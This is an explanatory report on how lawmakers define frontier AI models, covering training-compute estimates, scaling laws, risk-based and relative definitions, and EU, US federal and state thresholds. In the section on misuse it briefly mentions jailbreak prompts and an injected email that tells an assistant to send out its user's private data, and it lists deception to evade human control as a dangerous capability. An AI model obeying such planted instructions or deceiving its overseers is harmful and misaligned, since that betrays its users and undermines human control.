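# What Counts as a Frontier AI Model in Regulation: Hazardous Capabilities, Mixture-of-Experts, Multimodality and Compute

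## Basic concepts of AI models and training compute

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable or most heavily trained models of its time. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (Afridi, Ullah and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a very powerful model at the top of what the public can use. Lawmakers in the European Union and some US states have placed extra duties on the developers of such models. In the EU, these include evaluating the model, reporting serious incidents and keeping the model secure. Every such law needs a test for which models it covers, and that test determines how much work the regulator takes on. EU law presumes that a model belongs to its strictest class if training it took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. About 30 publicly available models had passed that level as of April 2025. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts between 103 and 306 by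 the end of 2028, though not all of them would be on sale in Europe.

A regulator needs to know whether a model counts as frontier before its release, because release can be hard to undo. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a developer cannot recall a model it has published for download, and users can remove the model's safeguards and run it where nobody monitors them. Developers can test a model's capabilities only once the model exists, and the tests take time to prepare. They can estimate training compute earlier, because they have to reserve the chips before training starts. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) therefore ask developers to estimate the total before the main training run. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research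 centre, adds that outsiders can check the figure against hardware records without seeing a company's designs. It also notes that compute tracks cost, so a rule based on compute falls on the developers with the most money.

### From raw data to a model in use

Most of the models in question are foundation models, which are trained on broad data and which developers can adapt to many tasks. Such a model is a neural network, a long series of simple calculations arranged in layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, multiplies them by stored numbers, adds up the products and passes the results to the next layer. The stored numbers are the model's parameters, or weights, and training adjusts them. GPT-3, which OpenAI presented in 2020, has 175 billion parameters.

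Developers first collect text from across the internet, remove duplicates and filter out some harmful material. Software then cuts the text into tokens, the units that the model processes. A token may be a short word or a piece of a longer one. The models in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) used a fixed vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. A modality is a kind of input or output, such as text, image, audio, video or action. In modalities other than text, a token can be a patch of an image or a slice of sound.

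Next, in pretraining, the model receives a stretch of text and computes, at each position, the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. The training software compares these probabilities with the actual next token, calculates how each parameter contributed to the error, and shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. The largest models repeat this process over trillions of tokens, for weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. GPT-3 was a base model, so its users had to write their requests as patterns for it to complete.

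Post-training turns the base model into something easier to use. In supervised fine-tuning, developers continue training it on selected examples, such as good answers to questions. In reinforcement learning, the model produces outputs, and the software adjusts it to favor the kinds that earn a reward. The reward may reflect human preferences or come from an automatic check, such as whether a mathematical answer is right or a program runs.

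Post-training used to take little compute. Erben and colleagues estimate that supervised fine-tuning of Meta's Llama 3 model with 405 billion parameters took about 1% as much computation as its pretraining. For DeepSeek-R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek built for step-by-step reasoning, they estimate that post-training took roughly 20% of the compute budget. They say they would not have anticipated this change a year earlier, though it is a single case and most developers publish no such breakdown.

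Before release, developers usually combine the model with other software to form a system. ChatGPT, for example, combines several models with a chat interface, web access and content filters. Inference is the use of a trained model to respond to requests, with its parameters held fixed. So-called reasoning systems write out long intermediate steps before they answer, which takes more computation per request. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, improvements since early 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from this extra computation during inference. Training compute includes post-training but not the computation used to answer users' requests.

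### Counting the operations

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one arithmetic operation, such as an addition or multiplication, on numbers in the format that computers use for fractions. Training compute is the total number of these operations used to train a model. Chip makers use a similar-looking unit, FLOP per second, to measure speed. Nvidia's H100, a chip common in large training runs, has a peak speed of nearly 10^15 FLOP per second at 16-bit precision.

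For most language models, two quantities give a good estimate of the total. With N for the number of parameters and D for the number of training tokens, training compute C is

C ≈ 6ND.

The six comes from counting the operations that involve one parameter as the model processes one token. In the forward pass, in which the model computes its prediction, it multiplies the parameter by an incoming number and adds the product to a running sum, which makes two operations.

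The backward pass traces the error back through the layers and computes two results for each parameter. The first is how much the error would change if the parameter changed, which is used to adjust the parameter. The second is how much the error would change if the incoming number changed, which is used to adjust the layer before, where that number was produced. Each result takes about one multiplication and one addition, so the backward pass takes about four operations per parameter for each token. The forward pass takes about two, so training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6ND operations. Inference uses only the forward pass, so a finished model takes about 2N operations to read or generate a token.

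*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) set out this estimate, with its factor of six. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, reached the same factor by tripling the compute for the forward pass. *CWM* (2025), on a model for writing code, derives it from the two sets of results that the backward pass requires. The factor is still used in *ScAn-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for methods of predicting how models improve with size, in its formula for language models.

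The short formula leaves out most of the computation for attention, the mechanism that relates each token to the others in the same text. This computation grows with the length of the text. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* treats it as negligible when the text has far fewer tokens than twelve times the model's width, which is the length of the list of numbers that represents each token. The GPT-3 paper put it at usually less than 10% of the total. For Llama 3.1 405B, a large modern model, Erben and colleagues calculated 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP from the short formula and 4.06 × 10^25 from a detailed count, a gap of about 6%. Most of that model's training examples were about 8,000 tokens long, and about 5% of the training used texts of 131,000 tokens. The gap would be larger for a model trained mainly on very long texts.

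Take a model with 100 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens. Suppose that it is a dense model, one that uses all its parameters for every token. (A Mixture-of-Experts model sends each token through only a few of many parallel sub-networks, called experts, so N in the formula must then be the number of parameters active for any one token.) Each token costs 6 × 10^11 operations, and the whole run costs

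6 × (100 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 9 × 10^24 FLOP.

Ten thousand H100 chips running at 40% of their peak speed would need about 26 days for this.

The result is just under the EU threshold of 10^25, and small changes can move it across. With 17 trillion tokens instead of 15 trillion, the total is 1.02 × 10^25. Halving the model's size and doubling its training data leaves the total unchanged, because only the product of the two counts. If post-training adds 1% to the pretraining total, as in the estimate for Llama, the model stays below the threshold. If post-training takes a fifth of the whole budget, as with DeepSeek-R1, the total rises to about 1.13 × 10^25, which is above it. The European Commission also accepts estimates with an error margin of 30%, so the true figure for a model reported at 9 × 10^24 could be as high as 1.17 × 10^25. A compute threshold can separate models that differ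 by a factor of ten, but it is a poor way to separate models with similar totals.

### Why more compute has meant better prediction

The case for counting operations rests on scaling laws, which are regular patterns in how a model's prediction error, called the loss, falls as its developers add parameters, data and computation. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, averaged over the text's tokens. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one in four would do as well as someone guessing among four equally likely options.

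Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, give the most widely used formula for it, here with more familiar letters:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

A, B, α and β are positive numbers that researchers fit to the results of many training runs. E is the error that even an ideal model would make, because text is partly unpredictable. *Scaling Properties of Speech Language Models* (2024) identifies E with the entropy of the text, the standard measure of its unpredictability. The term with N is the error due to the network's limited size, which shrinks as the model grows. The term with D is the error due to limited data, which shrinks as the number of training tokens increases. Since compute is proportional to N times D, a developer with a larger compute budget can reduce both terms.

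If the developer divides the compute budget optimally between model size and data, the loss above the floor falls in proportion to C^(−αβ/(α+β)). If α and β are both 0.3, for illustration, the exponent is −0.15, and ten times the compute removes about 29% of the loss above the floor. The next tenfold increase removes 29% of what is left. The returns diminish in absolute terms but remain predictable, which is why companies have been willing to pay for ever larger runs. The pattern also holds across developers. Erben and colleagues reproduce a comparison of 231 language models by the research group Epoch AI, in which larger runs clearly go with lower loss.

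The scaling law assumes that developers divide compute efficiently between parameters and training data. The 2020 study held that parameters should grow much faster than data, but Hoffmann and colleagues concluded in 2022 that the two should grow at the same rate. In the meantime, companies trained large models on too little text, and those models had a higher loss than they could have reached with the same compute.

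Training settings, such as how far each step shifts the parameters, also matter. Lourie and colleagues trained models with between 4 and 34 million parameters and tried different numbers of settings at each size. They found no visible scaling law with 4 settings and obtained an accurate one only with 256. Larger models were less sensitive to the settings, but the largest they tested had 268 million parameters, far fewer than any model that a law on frontier models would cover.

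### Why lower error does not reveal which abilities appear

Loss is an average over all kinds of text, and it is only loosely related to the particular abilities that interest regulators, such as finding security flaws in software. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that performance followed a predictable curve in only 18 (39%). On the other 28, results got worse with scale, changed direction, fluctuated, showed no trend, or stayed flat and then rose abruptly. Abrupt rises are hard for regulators to anticipate by testing smaller models because, as *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) points out, performance on such tasks looks the same at every smaller scale.

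Steady improvement can produce such a jump. If a task takes ten steps and all must be right, a model that gets each step right half the time completes the task about once in a thousand attempts. At 80% per step it succeeds in 11% of attempts, and at 90% in 35%. Scoring only completed tasks would make the ability seem to appear suddenly, even though scoring individual steps would show progress throughout. Better measures therefore remove some of the surprises but, according to Lourie and colleagues, not all of them.

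Loss is a better guide to ability when models share the same pretraining data. Lourie and colleagues cite evidence that such models have the same abilities if they have the same loss, even when their size and design differ. This helps a company compare versions of its own model, but it is less useful to a regulator comparing companies, which each have their own data and seldom disclose them. Even when the relationship holds, it doesn't let anyone predict which abilities come with a loss that no model has yet reached.

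Erben and colleagues find that compute correlates weakly with performance across many tasks combined and does not reliably predict performance on a single task. Post-training weakens the relationship further. Models once needed about 34 billion parameters to reach 80% accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school-level mathematics problems. Erben and colleagues cite a 1.3-billion-parameter model whose accuracy rose from 45% to 68% after fine-tuning on high-quality synthetic data, meaning examples that other models had generated. The fine-tuning took about 2% of the model's original training compute.

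## Defining frontier models by what they can do

Training compute only loosely predicts particular abilities, so a law could instead define frontier models by the abilities themselves. The best-known definition of this kind comes from *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), a white paper by 24 researchers at universities, think tanks and AI companies. It defines frontier models as highly capable foundation models that "could possess dangerous capabilities sufficient to pose severe risks ...". The UK government, which hosted the first AI Safety Summit that year, chose a simpler test, which is whether a model at least matches the capabilities of the most advanced models of the day. The two definitions cover much the same models until older or cheaper models could also be dangerous.

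### The risk-based definition, phrase by phrase

Anderljung and colleagues don't set a score that a model must reach to be "highly capable". As a starting point, they suggest looking for models that advance the state of the art, identified by their training compute, perhaps when it exceeds that of any earlier model. Applying their capability-based definition this way therefore still depends on measuring compute.

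Foundation models are trained on broad data, so limiting the definition to them excludes narrow models but requires a regulator to decide what counts as broad. The paper proposes calling data broad if it covers many economically or strategically useful tasks, but says this may not be precise enough for a law. A large collection of web text would meet that test, while a set of weather records would not. A regulator could instead list the designs or behaviours that make something a foundation model, such as answering questions competently on many topics.

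The word "could" widens the class more than any other. Many of the duties the paper proposes, such as assessing a model's risks before release, apply before anyone knows what the model can do, so a definition that required proof of danger would take effect too late. In the paper's view, no foundation model in use in 2023 was dangerous enough to pose severe risks, but it advises regulators to assume that the next generation might be. It also concedes that there is no rigorous way to tell in advance whether a planned model will qualify.

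Their examples of "dangerous capabilities" include helping a non-expert to make a biological or chemical weapon, and evading human control through deception. They do not specify how good a model must be at these tasks. An expert regulator could keep a list of the capabilities that count and revise it as technology and society change. They worry that the list would grow until it overburdened developers, and suggest that a legislature could prevent this by specifying the factors the regulator must consider.

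"Severe risks to public safety" here means significant physical harm, or global disruption of key functions of society, whether through misuse or by accident. The definition is meant to cover only harms too serious for a remedy after the event to be enough. It considers the harm a model adds to what would have happened without it, so whether a model qualifies depends partly on conditions outside the model. If society's defences improve, the same model can drop out of the class.

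The paper illustrates the range of risk with examples from biology. An assistant that reads and combines scientific literature as well as a person can, but has no new ideas, would show no severe risk, though much uncertainty would remain. An assistant that could design a new pathogen able to cause a pandemic, and order its manufacture on its own, would pose a severe risk.

### Why such models might need rules of their own

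Many AI rules focus on where a model is used, such as in policing or critical infrastructure. Anderljung and colleagues argue that such rules would miss some of the worst risks, for three reasons.

Capabilities can arise unexpectedly, both during and after training. Users found after release that models solved more problems when asked to reason step by step. Connecting a model to a calculator or a search engine also extends what the system can do without changing the model. A foundation model has so many possible uses that nobody can test them all.

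Misuse is hard to prevent after deployment. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but users keep finding prompts that get around this training. Attackers can also hide instructions in material that a model reads, such as an email telling an AI assistant to send out its user's private data. The same ability often has both good and bad uses. For example, companies and propagandists both want persuasive writing, and a developer cannot know during training which of them will ask for it.

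Capabilities also spread beyond their first developer. Training a leading model is expensive and running it is cheap, so far more people could misuse one than could build one. In February 2023 Meta gave approved researchers access to the weights of its LLaMA model, and within a week people had posted them on several websites. DeepMind had a model that outperformed GPT-3 about seven months after OpenAI announced it. Stanford researchers spent less than $600 on an imitation of ChatGPT, although later research suggested that this method does not reproduce the abilities of the larger model. These examples are not necessarily typical.

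The three problems make each other worse. A developer who overlooks a dangerous ability may release the model with no safeguard against it, and by the time anyone notices, it may be impossible to recall the copies. This is a good argument for checks before release but a weaker one for any particular boundary, because users can also jailbreak, copy and improve models well behind the leaders. The case for singling out a small class of models rests mainly on how severe the possible harm is.

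Another reason for caution about the paper is that some of its co-authors worked for Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft. Anderljung, Schuett and Trager acknowledge this in *Frontier AI Regulation*, their shorter summary of the paper, and call it healthy to suspect a bias towards company interests.

### Comparing models with the current leaders

For its summit at Bletchley Park, the UK government defined frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that are useful for many kinds of work and "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". Applying this test does not require estimating how dangerous a model is. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), which companies agreed to, uses nearly the same wording.

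The Frontier AI Safety Commitments dropped the word "today's" from the Bletchley Declaration's phrase "today's most advanced models". Read literally, "today" could mean November 2023, which would fix the threshold at that year's models. Without the word, the threshold clearly rises whenever a better model appears. The Commitments also refer to "models or systems", so a developer could reach the threshold by building better tools around a weaker model.

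Toner and Fist, of the Washington research centres CSET and CNAS, explain the trade-off between defining frontier models by a fixed level of risk and defining them by a moving frontier. If the law sets a fixed level, more models pass it every year, and the class comes to include models far behind the state of the art, which most people wouldn't call "frontier". If the class moves with the frontier, a model leaves it when better ones appear, even though it could help an attacker as much as before. This problem is more serious with models that anyone can download. According to the UK government's *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* (2023), open-source models would almost certainly keep improving behind the frontier, so they could become dangerous without ever entering the class.

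Toner and Fist still consider the moving frontier more workable, because they think governments should begin by finding out what the newest models can do. They also describe a "thicker" frontier that includes some models behind the best ones. This reduces the problem, but someone then has to decide how far behind a model can be and still count as frontier.

The risk-based class need not grow forever either. Anderljung and colleagues suggest that a regulator could declare that a model poses no severe risk if a period of monitoring, such as 12 months, produces no clear evidence of one. The regulator could then exempt new models that it expects to perform worse than a model already known to be safe. Relative performance is hard to predict, however, because a model trained with less compute may have a better algorithm or better data.

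Definitions from 2026 mostly follow the relative approach. *What Are Frontier AI Models?* (Sexton, 2026), a memo for the US think tank Third Way, applies the term to the state of the art at a given time. In May 2026, Sexton counted seven such models, including GPT-5.5 from OpenAI, Mistral Large 3 from the French company Mistral and DeepSeek V4. He gives no minimum score for inclusion, so a developer with a slightly less capable model could not tell from the memo whether it counted.

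The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) has the widest definition. It covers models at the frontier of capability in general-purpose or specialised domains, along with agents, robots and other systems that developers build on them. The report sets no fixed threshold for compute or parameters, and the boundary moves with a system's tools and permissions as well as with the technology. The writing group was drawn largely from Chinese institutions but does not speak for any government. According to the report, China's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, from September 2026, distinguishes risks by whether they arise in the technology, in its application or as a consequence of its use.

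*A Frugal AI Framework for India* (Ravindran, Venkataraghavan and colleagues, 2026), an academic proposal from the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, finds no agreed definition of a frontier model. It lists relative capability, capability combined with risk, and training compute as rival tests, citing guidance from the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security for the first. It recommends that public bodies define the task first and then choose the smallest model that can do it, which would make it less important to most public projects whether a model counts as frontier.

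### What a legal definition can measure

Whichever definition lawmakers choose, companies and courts must be able to tell whether a model meets it. If they cannot, some companies will spend money complying with rules that do not apply to them, and others will break the law by mistake. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, from the research organisation the Institute for Law and AI, compares the elements that a definition could use.

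Technical inputs, such as training compute, the number of parameters and the amount of data, give the most certainty because developers can count them. But they relate only indirectly to the risks the law is meant to address, since compute is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk. As training methods improve, capable models may fall below a fixed threshold. Such a threshold also encourages avoidance. Toner and Fist compare it with the US rule that banks must report transactions above $10,000, which led many people to split large payments into smaller ones.

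Capability metrics are closer to the purpose of regulation and do not go out of date when training becomes more efficient. However, tests that accurately measure a general-purpose model's capabilities are notoriously hard to design. The results also come only after training, so they can help regulators control a model's release but do little to help them control its development.

The analysis treats risk as a separate element. A definition based on risk could exempt a model that is very capable but demonstrably safe. Risk is even harder to measure than capability, and a definition based on it would give companies and regulators more to argue about in court.

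A definition with an epistemic element depends partly on how well regulators understand a model. US chemicals law already works this way. The Environmental Protection Agency keeps a list of known substances, and any substance not on the list counts as new and needs a licence. A model would likewise leave the frontier class once regulators were familiar with it. This fits the ordinary meaning of "frontier" well, but it is difficult to enforce. The law would need either a measurable sign of unfamiliarity or an official with the power to decide, and a developer could not be sure of the decision beforehand.

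Deployment context covers who uses a model and how many users it has. User numbers are fairly easy to check and matter for harms that grow with use. But they are of little help in judging a model's worst possible use, so deployment context works only alongside other elements.

Lawmakers can combine these elements. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in 2023 and President Trump later revoked, expressed its purpose through a broad description of dangerous abilities. For certainty, it added a compute figure that companies could check, and it required the Department of Commerce to replace that figure with detailed technical conditions.

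Such an arrangement works only if someone keeps the details up to date. In the 1990s, US export controls defined a supercomputer by its theoretical speed. Ordinary computers soon reached that speed, and the government had to revise the figure repeatedly. Eventually the measure itself became useless, which left the controls ineffective for several years. Updating a US federal rule can take several months to several years. The Supreme Court's *Loper Bright* decision also ended the practice of courts accepting an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. If Congress wants an agency to define frontier models, it is safest to say so explicitly in the law.

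### Three test cases

A model released in 2026 with the abilities of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of early 2023, would fail the relative test because it would be far behind the leaders. In 2023 it would have passed easily. The UK government's (2023) session summaries from the summit describe GPT-4 and its equivalents as the latest frontier systems and as making attacks slightly easier for less skilled people.

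It probably falls outside the risk-based definition too, but for a different reason. Anderljung and colleagues did not think that the models of GPT-4's time posed severe risks, and a regulator would by now have three years of experience with models at that level. If someone found a fine-tuning method or a set of tools that made the model dangerous, the risk-based definition would then cover it, but the relative one would do so only if the improved version matched the current leaders.

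Narrow models for designing proteins or pathogens are a harder case. Anderljung and colleagues leave narrow models out of their definition even when they are dangerous. Their example is a drug-discovery system that proposed more than 40,000 toxic molecules, including known chemical weapons, when researchers told it to look for them. They reason that someone who builds such a tool intends the harm or can at least foresee it, so targeted laws and ordinary liability suit the case better. That reasoning is weaker for a biologist who builds a design tool for medicine and publishes it, because another person may use it to cause harm. A foundation model still counts as frontier if someone could fine-tune it to be dangerous in one narrow field.

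The UK and Seoul definitions also exclude the biological model, since it is not general-purpose. The summit's scope did include some narrow AI with dangerous capabilities, but the UK government's discussion paper for the event, *Frontier AI*, did not cover powerful narrow systems. The World Internet Conference's definition would include the model if it led its field, and Executive Order 14110 set a lower compute threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Toner and Fist consider how to treat narrow models an open question and doubt that a single set of rules can cover everything. A separate rule for biological models seems better, since it requires different tests and experts.

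The last case is a cheap new model that matches the leading ones. Both definitions cover it, because neither mentions cost. If the leading models could be dangerous, so could an equally capable one that cost a hundredth as much. But such a model would be hard to find. Anderljung, Schuett and Trager expected frontier models to need at least hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of computing, so the rules would apply to only a handful of rich companies. A regulator who watches only those companies would first hear of the cheap model when it was published.

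California's bill SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, shows how much a definition's wording affects which models it covers. The May 2024 version covered any model that developers could reasonably expect to perform as well as one trained with more than 10^26 operations in 2024. This would have included a cheaply trained model that performed that well. In the final version, legislators replaced this clause with a requirement that the training compute cost more than $100 million, which would have excluded such a model.

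Someone must also establish that the cheap model matches the leading ones. A developer can train a small model on a larger one's outputs, which is called distillation. Ravindran and colleagues cite evidence that this can pass on new patterns of reasoning, but the Stanford imitation of ChatGPT fell short of the original. A good score on popular tests does not show whether the small model also gained the dangerous abilities, so a regulator would have to test for those directly.

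### Is the term hype, or too vague for law?

Some critics reject the term altogether. Ravindran and colleagues summarise Helfrich's (2024) argument that "frontier AI" is hype, and that talk of hypothetical catastrophes distracts from the harm AI already does. Part of this is hard to dispute, since even Toner and Fist write that discrimination, disinformation and job losses do not come mainly from the most advanced systems, and that a government concerned only with the frontier would neglect them. Anderljung and colleagues argue that frontier rules should be one part of a wider policy, and that the risks of present systems also need urgent attention.

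The danger has become harder to dismiss as hypothetical since 2024, at least for cyberattacks. Sexton reports that Anthropic and OpenAI limited access to their latest models in spring 2026 because the models were so effective at attack and defence, and gave selected organisations early access to speed up security repairs. The companies judged the models' effectiveness themselves, and they may gain from a reputation for powerful products. The World Internet Conference's writing group finds that the conditions that could trigger catastrophic risks in general are still poorly understood, while fraud, false information and failures in critical systems already do real damage. This supports rules for both kinds of harm and does not show that a special class for the most capable models is a mistake.

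The complaint about vagueness is stronger. Anderljung and colleagues concede that their definition is not precise enough for regulation and that none of the alternatives they considered is fully satisfying. Some of them would have preferred to define the frontier as work aimed at new and broad capabilities, which a regulator might recognise by a training run larger than that of any model in use. Vague words are common in statutes, and judges and agencies often clarify them over time, but a developer planning a large training run needs to know beforehand whether the law applies. Anderljung and colleagues therefore also suggest exempting all models below a clear line, such as 10^26 operations, so that small companies and universities can be certain they are exempt.

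## Defining frontier models by training compute in law

Anderljung and colleagues suggested a clear training-compute threshold below which every model would be exempt. Lawmakers have since made such thresholds the main legal test for frontier models. The EU AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25 operations. California, New York and Illinois use 10^26, as did a 2023 US executive order that is no longer in force, and a bill before the House of Representatives would apply 10^26 nationwide. The exception is a June 2026 executive order, which contains no compute figure and leaves the director of the US National Security Agency (NSA) to set a threshold using secret tests of hacking ability.

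| Regime | Term used | Compute line | Test of the developer's size | Who can change the line | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | General-purpose AI model with systemic risk | More than 10^25 (a presumption) | None | European Commission, by delegated act | In force, with fines possible since August 2026 |
| Executive Order 14110 (US, 2023) | Dual-use foundation model | More than 10^26, or 10^23 for mainly biological data | None | Department of Commerce | Revoked in January 2025 |
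| California SB 53 | Frontier model | More than 10^26 | Extra duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | Legislature, with yearly advice from a state department | In force |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Frontier model | More than 10^26 | Extra duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | Legislature | Signed, takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier model | More than 10^26 | Extra duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | Legislature | State statute |
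| Executive Order 14409 (US, 2026) | Covered frontier model | None | None | Director of the NSA, who sets a capability threshold | In force, but the framework was still unpublished in October |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Frontier model | More than 10^26 | Two higher tiers, by revenue and AI spending | An official in the Department of Commerce, upwards only | Bill, sent to House committees in July 2026 |

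### The European Union's presumption

Under the EU AI Act, a general-purpose AI model is classed as having "systemic risk" if it has "high-impact capabilities". Recital 111 in the act's preamble, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, explains these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. This standard shifts as models advance, as it does in the Bletchley and Seoul documents, but is now in binding law. To apply it directly, an official would have to decide which models are the most advanced and how to compare others with them. Article 51 therefore presumes that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has high-impact capabilities.

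The figure has not changed since the act became law in 2024. The EU amended the act in July 2026 through a package called the Digital Omnibus, mainly to postpone the rules for high-risk uses of AI. The European Commission's *Article 51*, a page showing the text as of 27 July 2026, still gives 10^25. Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists the systemic-risk duties among the rules that the package left on their original timetable.

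The Commission can raise or lower the figure without a new statute. Article 51 requires it to amend the figure when necessary to reflect the state of the art, for example because of better algorithms or more efficient hardware. The Commission would do so by delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object.

A provider, the act's word for a company that puts a model on the market, must notify the Commission. ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 52 AI Act Procedure* gives the deadline as two weeks after the model meets the condition or after "it becomes known that it will be met". A company that has reserved enough chips for a run of 3 × 10^25 FLOP already knows that the model will meet the condition, so it cannot wait until the run is over. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112* justifies this early deadline on the grounds that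 training takes considerable planning and developers allocate the compute in advance. If a provider fails to notify, the Commission can designate the model on its own initiative.

Along with the notification, the provider may argue that its model does not belong in the class. According to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), the argument has to rest on the model's capabilities. The definition of high-impact capabilities makes such arguments easier over time. A model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 2023 was close to the best in the world, while a new model trained with the same amount in 2026 could be well behind. The same presumption applies to both, but the later model's provider would have better evidence against it. The provider still bears the burden of proof, and the act describes successful rebuttals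 as exceptional.

The Commission can also designate a model below the compute threshold. It may act on its own or after a "qualified alert" from its advisory panel of independent scientists, but it must find that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models with high-impact capabilities. It must consider the criteria in Annex XIII, which include, in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13*, the number of parameters, the quality or size of the data set, the training compute, the kinds of input and output, the results of capability tests, and the model's reach in the European market. The act presumes that this reach is high once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access. A provider with new reasons can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation after six months.

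This power lets the EU cover a model that matches the leading ones but took less compute to train. It is slower than the presumption because officials must notice the model and justify a decision about it, and the developer has no two-week deadline to report it.

A general-purpose model's classification affects what its provider must do. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), every provider of such a model must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Only providers of models in the systemic-risk class must also assess and reduce systemic risks. The duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not impose fines for breaches until 2 August 2026. Most of the relevant providers have signed a code of practice on how to comply, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement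 powers related to AI Act obligations*.

### The American figure of 10^26

The US number comes from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. The order applied to "dual-use foundation models", meaning models with both civilian and dangerous uses. To meet the definition, a model had to be trained on broad data, generally without labels added by people, have at least tens of billions of parameters and be useful in a wide range of contexts. It also had to perform well, or be easy to modify to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. A model with this underlying ability met the definition even if its safeguards blocked all dangerous requests.

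Until the Department of Commerce wrote technical conditions, the order applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. Because it counted integer operations, which are arithmetic on whole numbers, developers could not avoid the rule by changing the number format. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23 operations. Companies with models above these thresholds had to report their training plans, their protections for model weights and their safety test results to the government.

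The order also set a hardware threshold, requiring anyone with a computing cluster theoretically capable of 10^20 operations per second to report its location and computing power. That is roughly 100,000 H100 chips, which would perform 10^26 operations in 29 days at 40% of their peak speed. With both thresholds, the government would know who had the hardware for a training run of that size and who reported planning one.

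Epoch AI has estimated that OpenAI used about 2 × 10^25 operations to train GPT-4. If so, the EU threshold covered the leading model of 2023, while the American threshold was about five times GPT-4's training compute and applied to models that nobody had yet built. President Trump revoked the American order on 20 January 2025, before the Department of Commerce had finalized the technical conditions. The order's threshold and its phrase "integer or floating-point operations" now appear in California law.

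### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law in September 2025, a year after the governor vetoed SB 1047. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archived copy of the act, defines a foundation model as a model trained on a broad data set, designed for generality of output and adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks. A frontier model is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, a total that includes the developer's later fine-tuning. Unlike the 2023 executive order, the act does not mention danger in this definition. It defines catastrophic risk separately and requires developers of covered models to assess it.

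A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training such a model, if it intends to use that much compute, so it has legal duties while the compute used so far is still far below 10^26 operations. It must publish a short transparency report with each new frontier model, covering the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. It must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days of discovering them.

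Most of the demanding duties apply only to large frontier developers, whose gross revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. They must write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and review it every year. They must also publish summaries of their risk assessments and of the role of outside evaluators. They must send the state a summary of the risks from models they use internally every three months, or on another reasonable schedule.

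The revenue test produces some odd results. It includes affiliates' revenue from any source, so a small laboratory owned by a supermarket chain would count as large. An independent start-up with billions of dollars from investors but few customers would not count as large, even if it trained the more capable model. Smaller frontier developers also face less serious consequences for a breach. Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* describes civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation that the attorney general can seek from large frontier developers.

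The California legislature expected its definitions to become outdated, so it requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, whether to change the meaning of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The first two terms are meant to track the frontier of AI development, and the third is meant to apply to well-resourced companies. Like the EU, California uses a fixed number to define a moving frontier. However, the department can only recommend changes, which the legislature must then pass, whereas the European Commission can act under powers it already has.

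The act also requires the department to consider whether a developer could find out before training that the law applied, how simple this would be to determine, and whether outsiders could verify the answer. The department must follow any federal definition as far as this is consistent with the act's purposes. Compute does well on the first three criteria, so if the department wanted to replace it with a capability score, it would have to explain why the loss of certainty was worthwhile.

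Governor Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, with amendments that brought it close to California's law. Gluck finds the two acts' definitions identical, including the 10^26 threshold and the $500 million tier, apart from two qualifications. New York's act applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, and it exempts accredited universities to the extent that they do academic research.

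New York and California differ more in their procedures. In New York, large frontier developers may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without a current disclosure statement. They must renew this statement, which names the company's main owners, every two years. They also share the cost of running the programme. According to Gluck, New York's regulators can make rules on how the act works in practice, while California relies on recommendations to its legislature. New York's regulators can therefore settle some doubtful cases without a new statute.

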